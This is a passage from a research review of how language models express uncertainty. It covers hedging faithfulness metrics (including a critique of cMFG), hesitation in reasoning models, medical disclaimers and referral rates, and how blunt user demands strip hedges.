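In the tenant's country, notice periods don't depend on whether a flat is furnished. Suppose the system had nevertheless told the tenant, "Probably one month, but it depends on whether the flat is furnished, so check your inventory." The second half of that answer is wrong, but it does as well on the four questions as the advice about the date, because it is specific, gives a reason the answer could be wrong and includes a quick check.

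An invented reason for doubt could easily be worse than "this may vary". The tenant checks the inventory, finds an answer that seems to confirm one month, and stops worrying. If the contract is a newer one, the tenant is now more confident in a wrong answer than before and may not make a more useful check.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often models invent reasons for doubt. The shop experiment comes closest, because Liang and colleagues controlled what the assistant knew about each product. The table shows the share of replies in which one of the models, Llama-3-8b, described the feature the customer wanted as unspecified or uncertain.

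| What the assistant's data said about the feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Not specified | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks it | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The doubt was justified only in the middle row. If the three situations are equally common, about 36% of the doubtful replies before training concerned a feature that the assistant had information about. After training, the figure was about 43%, although doubtful replies had become much rarer. A customer couldn't have told these replies from the honest ones, because "the listing doesn't say" reads the same either way. A model's claim that it lacks information therefore isn't good evidence that it does. The figures don't show that the model made up excuses, since some of these replies may have been merely vague, and a model this small may sometimes have misread its data.

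Models also leave out real reasons for doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models attempted 471 answers to questions that lacked a needed detail. Only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the gap first, according to a search for typical phrases, which may have missed some. Researchers could also use such questions to study invented reasons. If they remove the date of a contract from a question, they know that the missing date is the right source of doubt, and could count how many answers mention it and how many give an invented reason.

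## Whether models' hedges follow their own confidence

Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals its confidence in a way that the wording of one answer can't. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses repeated answers to measure whether a model's hedges match its confidence.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

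The measure takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Ask the model the same question k more times, and count how many of the new answers contradict each claim. The share that don't is the model's intrinsic confidence in the claim.
3. Have another model, the judge, score how decisive each claim sounds. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of its wording alone.
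4. Take the gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence for each claim, average the gaps, and subtract the average from 1.

As formulas, for an answer with n claims:

conf(A) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict A) / k

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Suppose the system tells the tenant, "You must give notice in writing. The period is probably one month." It then answers the question 20 more times. None of the new answers contradicts the claim that notice must be in writing, so its confidence in that claim is 1.0. Eight of them give a period of two months, so its confidence in "one month" is 0.6. If the judge scores a flat statement at 1.0 and "probably" at 0.7, the gaps are 0 and 0.1, and faithfulness is 0.95.

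| Wording | Gap for "in writing" | Gap for "one month" | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on writing, "probably" on the period | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Flat on both | 0 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| "Probably" on both | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.80 |

In this case the measure penalizes a missing hedge and a needless one equally. It is therefore close to the fourth test, absence when confident, but it also covers the opposite mistake of sounding sure when the model isn't.

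Like other tests that look only at hedges, this test misses vague answers. If the system answers "you must give reasonable notice" all 21 times, confidence and decisiveness are both 1.0, so the answer counts as perfectly faithful.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat replies in which a model declines to answer. Yona and colleagues excluded such replies. *MetaFaith* (2025), a later study of the same problem, instructs its judge to give them a decisiveness score of 1.0. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, told human raters to give them 0. A reply such as "I can't say" can therefore count as completely decisive or not decisive at all, which makes scores hard to compare between models that decline at different rates.

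### How well the judge reads hedges

A model's confidence is easier to estimate than the decisiveness of its wording, because people disagree about what hedging words mean. On 100 examples, the confidence scores that Yona and colleagues got from their judge correlated at 0.97 with scores based on their own labels.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, with human ratings. On 300 short factual answers containing phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain", the judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.884 with the ratings people had given those phrases. This is a good result, although the judge's instructions included example scores for some of the same phrases. On 759 longer texts, the correlation fell to 0.629. When a cheaper version of the model scored the short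 answers one at a time, the correlation was only 0.436.

Tao and colleagues object that earlier checks relied on a survey of just 18 phrases. They collected a more varied set of 1,622 expressions with human ratings from 0 to 100 and ran the decisiveness prompt on them. With GPT-5 as the judge, the root-mean-square error was about 17 points, compared with about 7 for their own small model, which was trained on human ratings. The comparison probably favors their model, because they kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings they collected, and one filter removed ratings far from the average. Still, a 17-point error matters when the gap for a single claim might be 20 or 30 points.

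### The dataset score and the blanket hedge

Averaging faithfulness over all of a model's answers can give a high score to a model that never hedges, because its score would equal its average confidence. On easy questions, where it gives the same answer 95% of the time, it would score 0.95 without having to express doubt.

Yona and colleagues therefore used a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They divided confidence into ten equal ranges, averaged faithfulness within each range, and then averaged the ten results. As a group, answers with confidence around 0.25 count as much as answers with confidence around 0.95, even if there are far fewer of them.

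Researchers tested two GPT models and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions: PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which come from real users. When asked for a full answer in at most one sentence, none of the models hedged, although their repeated answers sometimes conflicted. Their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if uncertain, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.70, and the highest score was Gemini Ultra's on PopQA. These models are several generations old.

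Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) explain in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a score of 0.5 means the wording is independent of the model's confidence. They put leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 and conclude that these models' wording is weakly aligned with their confidence.

That reading doesn't survive a calculation. Take a system that gives every claim the same decisiveness d, whatever its confidence. Because cMFG weights all levels of confidence equally, the average gap is (d² + (1 − d)²)/2, and the score is:

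cMFG = 0.5 + d(1 − d)

A system that is always fully decisive (d = 1) scores 0.5, but one that always sounds half sure (d = 0.5) scores 0.75. Using ten ranges doesn't change this, because their midpoints, from 0.05 to 0.95, are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. The result holds as long as every range contains some answers and these average out near its middle.

The table gives scores for several ways of choosing words. The decisiveness values for "probably" and "about even" come from the example scores that Gani and colleagues gave their judge.

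| How the system chooses its words | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always flat | 0.50 |
| Always "probably" (0.69) | 0.71 |
| Always "about even" (0.51) | 0.75 |
| At random, any decisiveness from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| At random, either total certainty or total doubt | 0.50 |
| Exactly reversed, most decisive when least confident | 0.50 |
| Exactly matched to confidence | 1.00 |

So cMFG can reward a model for hedging every answer the same way. Wording unrelated to the model's confidence can score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75, which covers the entire range reported for leading models. A score of 0.5 doesn't show that wording is unrelated to confidence, since wording that exactly reverses the model's confidence also scores 0.5. In 2024, Yona and colleagues gave 0.5 as the baseline both for always answering decisively and for answering at a random level of decisiveness, but the random baseline is 0.5 only if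 the choice is between the two extremes.

Yona and colleagues warned in 2026 that a model which hedges uniformly "provides no signal", but their own measure would give such a model a better score than one that never hedges.

The main findings from 2024 mostly hold. The finding that models didn't hedge by default is a direct observation, and 0.5 is the right baseline for a model that never hedges. Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best results with prompts, and found only a weak correlation. That plot is better evidence than the score, because an identical hedge on every answer can't produce a correlation.

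The problem matters more for claims of improvement. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports scores of 0.78 to 0.80 for a model trained to hedge. These are only 0.03 to 0.05 above what a model could score by always hedging with "about even", though they are far above the baseline of 0.5. The trained model may well hedge far more selectively than that, but the score is not enough to show it.

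Later work has refined cMFG to solve a different problem. Some models are never very unsure, which leaves the lower ranges of confidence empty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) points out that filling each empty range with 0.5 penalises such a model unfairly. If its confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and its wording matches perfectly, it gets 1.0 in four ranges and 0.5 in the other six, which average to 0.70. A model with a full range of confidence would score higher by saying "about even" every time.

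The refined score, cMFG*, covers only the confidence levels that a model actually has. This is fairer to the model with the narrow range but gives blanket hedging an even higher score. If confidence runs evenly from 0.6 to 1.0 and every answer says "very good chance" (0.81), the average gap is 0.10 and the score is 0.90. Gani and colleagues, who also use cMFG*, list two faults of the older score, but the blanket hedge is not one of them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) proposes a measure that represents the confidence in a phrase as a distribution instead of a single number. There seems to be no published reply to the blanket-hedge problem.

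Researchers could test whether a model's hedges follow its confidence by shuffling its decisiveness scores among its answers and recalculating cMFG. The score would stay the same for a model that hedges every answer equally but drop for one whose hedges follow its confidence. The size of the drop would show how much of the original score came from hedging the right answers.

### Whether "probably" keeps its meaning

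Faithfulness depends on how people understand hedges, but a model may use hedges consistently in its own way. For example, it may say "possibly" about claims that it repeats 80% of the time.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models' hedges follow their own confidence, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and Cohan told the models to give short answers, with at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain. For each phrase, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contained it. If "probably" appeared in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value would be 0.7. They treated the absence of a hedge as a phrase too, and dropped phrases that appeared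 fewer than ten times.

The table shows five of the models. The two error columns give the average distance between a phrase's value and the model's actual confidence in new sentences with that phrase. Spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' values divided by their mean, so a low figure means different phrases stand for similar levels of confidence. The last column shows how closely the rankings of phrases on two sets of questions match, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

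| Model | Error, same question set | Error, different set | Spread | Match in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Within one set of questions, each phrase stood for a fairly stable level of confidence. On a different set, GPT-5's error more than doubled, so someone who had learned what its "probably" means from trivia questions would often misread it in answers about something else. In eight of the 13 models, the confidence a phrase stood for also correlated at 0.60 or higher with the model's accuracy on each set, so the same word tended to mean less confidence on harder sets.

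When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the match in rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but one small Qwen model stayed at about 0.78. For most models, then, much of the reliable information is in whether a sentence has a hedge at all, and the choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little. Readers with different checking thresholds would need at least two distinguishable grades of hedge, which these models don't dependably provide.

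Some of the low spread may occur because the models were confident. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence generally ran from 0 to 1 on each set of questions. But a few very uncertain answers are enough to produce that range, even if the model is nearly certain of all the others. The phrases would then have similar values and small errors, even if the model were neither especially good nor especially bad at choosing words. Gemini 3.1 Pro fits this pattern, with the lowest errors and a tiny spread.

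Liu and Cohan also tested four models with a prompt telling the model that it is well aware of its own uncertainty, which earlier work had found to raise cMFG. The spread shrank for all four, most for Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell from 0.29 to 0.13. This would be expected if part of the gain in cMFG came from hedging more rather than from hedging in the right places, though other explanations are possible.

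Models seem to have trouble choosing the right word for a probability even when they are given it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, samples of simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. The models had to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually picked the same phrase when they were given the same numbers again, but their phrases didn't reliably rise with the probability. Giving the models the most likely value, so that they didn't have to estimate it, didn't solve the problem. A model could therefore measure its own confidence perfectly and still choose the wrong phrase for it.

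The models did even worse at describing how certain each prediction was, but that task may have been unreasonable. For a prediction near 50%, the least certain version had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points and the most certain about 1.6. Someone could fairly call both "highly certain", but the scoring penalised models that left phrases unused. Most of the nine models were also small.

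### Hesitation in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. These steps often contain remarks like "wait, let me check that", which look like signs of doubt. Gani and colleagues studied whether these remarks follow the model's confidence.

They tested seven models on up to 1,000 questions from each of five sets: AIME (competition mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level science), HLE (very hard expert questions), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (puzzles told as stories). The judge scored the decisiveness of every step. Repeating a whole chain would produce different steps each time, so Gani and colleagues estimated confidence in three other ways:

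- Resampling: give the model the question and its own steps up to a certain point, let it continue ten times, and count how many continuations agree with the original next step.
- Token probabilities: measure how strongly the model favours a few possible next words over the alternatives.
- Internal states: combine the probabilities of the words in a step with information from the model's internal activity, and carry some of the doubt from earlier steps forward.

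The two main models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, had average cMFG* scores of 0.66 and 0.67 with resampling, 0.78 and 0.76 with token probabilities, and 0.77 and 0.73 with internal states. Which model looks more faithful therefore depends on how one estimates confidence.

The correlation between decisiveness and confidence varies even more with how confidence is measured. Across whole chains, the rank correlation was 0.63 with token probabilities but only 0.10 with resampling. Gani and colleagues suggest that token probabilities do better because they follow the text's surface wording. Resampling is closest to the usual definition of intrinsic confidence, and by that measure the hedges had almost no relationship to confidence, despite a cMFG* of about 0.66.

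Another comparison tested two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, against versions that other researchers had trained on long reasoning examples. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA, with confidence and cMFG* based on internal states.

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence | cMFG* | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 800 |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 7,300 |
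| Qwen, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 800 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 8,100 |

The reasoning versions hesitated and corrected themselves much more, but their confidence didn't fall. They had apparently learned the style of doubt from their training examples. The ordinary Qwen model got the best score in the table by being almost always decisive and confident, so its score is little evidence of whether it would hedge when unsure.

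These results are limited as evidence about hedges in answers because the scores cover the model's working, not its final answer. In the working, "Wait, let me check that" isn't addressed to a reader, and it can be a useful step in solving a problem even if the model would write the same thing again. The models are also fairly old ones with public weights, because two of the three estimates need access to a model's internals. Gani and colleagues divided their token measure by 8 to fit it onto a scale from 0 to 1, and a different divisor would have changed the gaps. The correlations are safer evidence because they depend much less on the scale.

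### When a model is consistently wrong

Even if the hedges matched the model's confidence perfectly, the tenant would learn only whether the system would give the same answer again, not whether the answer is right.

DeepSeek-R1-8B's results on the hardest and easiest material illustrate the difference. The figures for confidence come from resampling.

| Questions | Right answers | Decisiveness | Confidence |
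|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 76% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| AIME | 63% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| SuperGPQA | 40% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| HLE | 6% | 0.68 | 0.65 |

On HLE, average decisiveness was within 0.03 of average confidence, and 94% of the answers were wrong. A chain can include many correct steps before a wrong answer, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But a reader who judged by the tone of the reasoning would have been about as confident on HLE as on LegalBench.

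A hedge that matches the model's confidence tracks error only as well as that confidence does. Yona and colleagues reviewed how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a lower confidence than a random right one. On realistic factual questions, AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of questions wrong. Reducing the wrong answers to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers would also withhold 52% of the right ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them.

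They see this as a reason to hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them. They also argue that faithfulness is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors, because it requires only that a model's wording match its own confidence, not that its answers be correct. They call the confident errors that remain "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. This is a sensible case for developers to aim for faithfulness, but the value of faithfulness to readers depends on calibration. If answers with a confidence of 0.6 are right only 30% of the time, a faithful "probably" encourages the tenant to act on an answer that is more likely wrong than right.

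A useful hedge can even lower the faithfulness score. A model trained before the tenancy law changed may have a confidence of 1.0 in "one month". If it says, "One month, if my information is up to date", a judge might score that at 0.8, and faithfulness would be 0.8. Dropping the condition would raise faithfulness to 1.0 but remove the only words that could lead a tenant with a newer contract to check.

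## Whether hedges and disclaimers appear on the answers that need them

A model can express its own confidence faithfully and still be wrong, so researchers also need to compare its hedges with the facts. *Wrong with Confidence* makes this comparison for five models with public weights: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before scoring any answers, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

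Researchers asked each model 142 factual questions, once in full and once without the key reference. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible response to the short version is to ask which chief. The models asked for clarification, or occasionally declined to answer, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They tried to answer the rest and were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions.

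### How often the hedged answers were wrong

Two raters sorted the wording of each answer into three levels. "I think" and "might" counted as hedged, and "definitely" as assertive. The middle level included plain statements but also "likely" and "generally", so some answers counted as unhedged contain a weak hedge.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The published percentages imply these counts:

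| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |
| All attempted answers | 518 | 651 | 44.3% |

The hedges were more common on wrong answers than on right ones, but they missed three-quarters of the wrong answers. Their AUROC was 0.56. For a hedge that is either present or absent, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the hedging rates on wrong and right answers. The invented hedges A and C from the earlier calculations would therefore score 0.80 and 0.55. The real hedges were about as good as hedge C, which was worthless to most readers.

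The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to full ones, a difference that could be due to chance, even though the incomplete questions were visibly missing information. Unhedged answers were wrong about 48% of the time on incomplete questions, compared with 35% on full ones. As mentioned earlier, only 5.7% of answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or noted the gap.

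### Which readers these hedges would help

When 64% of hedged answers and 40% of unhedged answers are wrong, the hedge changes whether a reader should check an answer only if checking would be between 40% and 64% as burdensome for that reader as an error.

If a mistake would lose 10 hours, that means a check that takes between 4 and 6.4 hours. Someone who can check in one hour should check every answer, hedged or not, and someone who would need seven should act on every answer without checking. The hedge helps most when a check takes about 4.4 hours, but even then it saves only 0.34 hours per answer, whereas a perfect hedge would save almost 2.5. The tenant with 1,000 euros at stake, whose threshold was 1%, is far below this range.

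The range depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose the models got only 10% of answers wrong on easier questions but kept the same hedging rates for wrong answers and for right ones. Hedged answers would then be wrong about 20% of the time and unhedged ones about 9%, so the hedge would be useful to readers with thresholds between 9% and 20%. That range would probably include more people with ordinary problems, but nobody knows whether the hedging rates would stay the same.

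### How far to trust these figures

The two raters agreed closely on which answers were right, but both marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. After scoring, the researchers used an AI model to help relabel 247 replies as abstentions, and they published the original labels alongside the new ones. Some requests for clarification are hedged, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", so counting them as wrong answers could have made hedges seem a more reliable sign of error than they were.

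The raters also agreed only moderately about hedging at first, with a kappa of 0.50. They reread the definitions, scored hedging again, and then agreed perfectly on the answers they had both scored. The registered plan allows rescoring, but this result is less reassuring than good initial agreement would have been.

Fourteen of the questions came from multiple-choice tests and referred to options that the models never saw. The models got 92% of their answers to these wrong, even when the questions were given in full. Leaving them out lowers the error rate to 34.1% on full questions and 48.8% on incomplete ones, so the gap remains.

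The researchers had planned to ask questions repeatedly but didn't, so it is impossible to tell how many of the unhedged errors were guesses and how many were wrong answers the model would have given every time. Only the guesses would be evidence that the hedges didn't match the model's own confidence.

### Stronger models and other signs of doubt

More capable models than these five exist, and they might hedge better. The closest comparison is *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026), which put 1,365 questions about MRI physics and scanners to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. Without answer options, the first three got only 58% to 61% right, so there were many errors to hedge. Across all 5,460 answers, hedging predicted errors about as well as chance (an AUROC of about 0.50).

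Radau concludes that uncertainty in an answer can't be used to identify unreliable answers. This is too strong, because he added the analysis afterwards, it covered one technical field, and an AI judge marked the answers. The design may also have removed some of the best hedges. For questions specific to one manufacturer, he told the models which scanner to assume, because otherwise some of them hedged about the context. This cut such replies from 1.7% to 0.07%. It was a reasonable way to test knowledge, but a hedge such as "this depends on your scanner" identifies a real source of doubt.

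*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), an older study of Llama 2 models, counted the hedging words in each answer. The count barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.53 for the models trained on human feedback. It was better at separating questions that have an answer from questions that don't, such as what color iPhone Einstein preferred, with an AUROC of 0.75. Hedges can apparently show that a question is odd without showing that an answer is likely to be wrong. A question with a missing detail often looks ordinary, which may be why answers to it contain so few hedges.

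Hedges can track error much better than this. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), models' answers included a separate "as far as I know" part for what they knew themselves. The table shows how often that part was right for each wording the models used.

| Wording | Qwen, share right | Llama, share right |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| None of these words | 58.7% | 61.1% |
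| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |

These four grades would be very useful to readers if they appeared often enough, but Qwen used none of the words in 67% of its answers. The two doubtful grades covered only about 14% of Qwen's errors, compared with about 41% of Llama's. The system also kept a well-calibrated numerical confidence score, which may have helped the models choose their words, so the results don't show how models hedge without such a score.

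Two other studies suggest that information about errors exists but doesn't reach the reader as hedges. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program trained to predict whether a model's response is correct. The program's AUROC was 0.863 on the original responses and 0.864 after the researchers deleted the hedging words, so its predictions didn't depend on those words. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), which covers seven reasoning models, 96.1% of answers were right when the working contained no hedges. The working was free of hedges on about a quarter of the questions overall, but on 53% for Claude and less than 1% for Gemini.

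The second result and the finding by Gani and colleagues that hesitation in a model's working often has little to do with its confidence could both be true, although they may seem to conflict. If models hesitate out of habit, a reader learns little from the hesitation, but its complete absence could still be a good sign. Someone who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model hesitated.

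### Why one count finds almost no disclaimers and another finds referrals everywhere

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from 2022 to 2025 on 500 health questions based on common internet searches. Medical disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of the 2022 models' answers and 0.97% of the 2025 models' answers.

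Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave 227 real patient queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the other study, told patients in this one to see a professional, without conditions, in 89% of its answers.

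The results differ mainly because the two studies counted different things as disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the model isn't a medical professional or isn't qualified to give medical advice. They deliberately excluded suggestions to consult a doctor, which made up most of what Reis and colleagues counted. This report treats the tenant's "please consult a professional" as a disclaimer, but only Reis and colleagues would count its medical equivalent.

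The questions also differed. Reis and colleagues kept only queries from people who had unexplained symptoms and had not yet seen anyone about them, discarding 773 of the original 1,000. "See a doctor" is a more natural reply to these people than to someone asking what a laboratory result means.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. About 85% of the answers recommended professional help, while 11% contained a disclaimer about AI or medical advice. Both rates come from the same answers, so different questions can't explain the gap. The disclaimer rate also varied widely between models. It was below 2% for 21 of them and 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

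Small changes in the task can affect the measured rate of disclaimers as much as the definition can. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that in 96.9% of its responses about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o said it couldn't give a formal diagnosis or medical advice. Sharma and colleagues tested late 2024 versions of the same model on chest X-rays and found disclaimers in only 1% or 2% of responses.

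The decline over time is also less certain than it appears from the headline figures. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the figure for each later year comes from a different mix of companies' models. For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model that included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average over their four 2025 models would be about 10%. Disclaimers did become rarer, but the rate for images probably didn't fall as low as 1.05%.

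### What medical warnings tell a patient

The table applies the four tests to three things that a patient might notice in an answer.

| | Tracks error? | Names the source of doubt? | Changes what the patient should do? | Absent when confident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not a medical professional" | No good evidence | Only a general one | Seldom | By 2025 mostly absent, confident or not |
| Any advice to see a professional | Hardly, at 97% | No | Only if the patient wouldn't have gone anyway | No |
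| How strong that advice is | Not tested | Sometimes | Often | Not tested |

**Disclaimers.** Sharma and colleagues found that models that read medical images more accurately included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). It is premature to regard this as a safety concern, as they do, or to welcome it, as a reader who wants warnings to track error might. Newer models tend to be more accurate and to include fewer disclaimers, so the correlation may reflect little more than release dates. It also compares whole models, so it doesn't help a patient decide which of one model's answers to doubt.

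Disclaimers did vary with the topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo put one on 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Its risk of error is unlikely to have differed that much between the two topics, and a mistake about a drug interaction is unlikely to matter less than one about mental health.

Sharma and colleagues recommend requiring disclaimers in all medical answers and adapting them to the severity of the case. Only the differences between disclaimers would help patients see which answers need more care. A required disclaimer might still remind new users what kind of system they are using, but so would a notice at the bottom of the screen.

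**Referrals.** When 97% of answers advise seeing a professional, a reader learns almost nothing about their own case from that advice. The advice can still be good. A patient with chest pain who had planned to wait until Monday should see one now, but the model would have told nearly everyone else to see one too. The urgency raters thought online advice was enough to begin with for 77 of the 227 queries, yet at least 57% of the answers to those queries contained an explicit or urgent referral.

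*Wrong with Confidence* reports a similar result for safety warnings. The researchers asked 50 harmless questions, such as why you should never mix bleach and ammonia, and found a caveat in 90.8% of the answers. When they began the questions with "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", the figure rose to 99.2%, even though some of the questions, such as those about ladders and grease fires, had nothing to do with prescriptions.

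**The strength of the advice** is more informative. Reis and colleagues used a five-level scale:

1. No disclaimer or referral.
2. A general disclaimer.
3. Advice to see someone if symptoms last, get worse or change.
4. Advice to see someone.
5. Advice to see someone urgently.

All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent queries. Low-urgency queries made up 34% of the total but only 7% of those that got an urgent referral (15 of 213 answers). High-urgency queries made up 18% of the total but only 3% of those that got anything weaker than an explicit referral (4 of 135 answers). A patient could therefore take an urgent referral as good evidence that the case isn't trivial, and advice weaker than an explicit referral as good evidence that it isn't an emergency.

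These grades mean different things depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 gave urgent advice 87 times, though only 40 queries were highly urgent. GPT-4o gave it 23 times, twice for low-urgency queries, so at most 21 of the 40 highly urgent queries received it. A patient used to GPT-4o would be needlessly alarmed by Claude's advice, while one used to Claude might take GPT-4o's calmer wording too lightly.

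The strength of the advice reflects how much harm a mistake or a delay could do (the loss L) rather than the probability of error p. An urgent referral can change what a patient should do even if the answer is no more likely to be wrong than any other. Reis and colleagues didn't assess whether the medical content was accurate, so nobody knows if the answers with urgent referrals were wrong more often.

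For a minor complaint, "see a doctor if the pain gets worse" (level 3) is often a better warning than "make an appointment", although the scale puts it lower because it ranks warnings by strength. The patient learns which observation would show that resting at home was a mistake, so this warning comes closest to naming a source of doubt. It also spares most people a visit. DeepSeek V3 used it in 19% of its answers, nearly twice as often as any other model.

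In *But it sounded confident*, disclaimers were only modestly and inconsistently associated with how willing people said they were to get a second opinion.

### Asking for a straight answer

If a hedge reflects the evidence, it should not disappear because the user sounds impatient. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an informal experiment that a high-school student posted on the forum LessWrong, tested how far the wording of a request changes the amount of hedging. It used 50 questions with a factual answer, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and 50 matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered each question in three versions:

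- an inviting one, which told the model to feel free to share caveats and nuances;
- the question alone;
- a demanding one, which added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me."

An AI judge scored the 900 answers for hedging, from 0 (none) to 4 (avoids commitment).

| Questions | Inviting | Question alone | Demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| Fact | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

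The evidence on remote work was the same in all three versions, so most of the hedging on opinion questions evidently depended on what the user seemed to want. The demanding version forbids qualifiers outright, so a model that leaves them out is following an instruction and isn't necessarily at fault. The experiment shows that users can stop models from hedging by telling them not to, but not that models drop hedges in response to tone alone. A fairer test of tone would have an impatient user who doesn't mention qualifiers.

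The experiment also can't show whether the missing hedges would have been useful. Opinion questions have no answer key, and the experiment didn't check the factual answers for correctness, though the questions were so easy that there would have been few errors. "It depends" may be the most accurate reply to a question about remote work, or a way to avoid answering. In one reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote flatly that eating meat is unethical, then added that it had removed the qualifiers because the user asked and that the result was misleading.

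The factual questions are the more informative comparison, even though the change was smaller. When invited to add caveats, models added them to facts they otherwise stated plainly. One answer was that water boils at 100°C at sea level, but that this can change with atmospheric pressure. Some of these caveats were reasonable (the number of continents does depend on the convention used), but others appeared mainly because the user had invited them.

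The scores are rough. GPT-4o-mini, one of the three models tested, was the judge. A human rater who scored a sample of 100 answers gave the same score on only 67, though 92 were within one point. Each model also answered each version only once. These limitations are still not enough to explain the differences on opinion questions, which are too large.

When a tenant demands a straight answer about the notice period, the lack of a "probably" is not evidence that the answer is certain, because the model may have left the word out only to meet that demand.

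Instructions that the user never sees could have the same effect. In *Wrong with Confidence*, every model was told to answer "accurately and concisely", and cutting hedges is an easy way to be concise. Without the word "concisely", the models might have hedged more of their errors, but they might have hedged more of their correct answers too.

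## What readers do with hedges in controlled experiments

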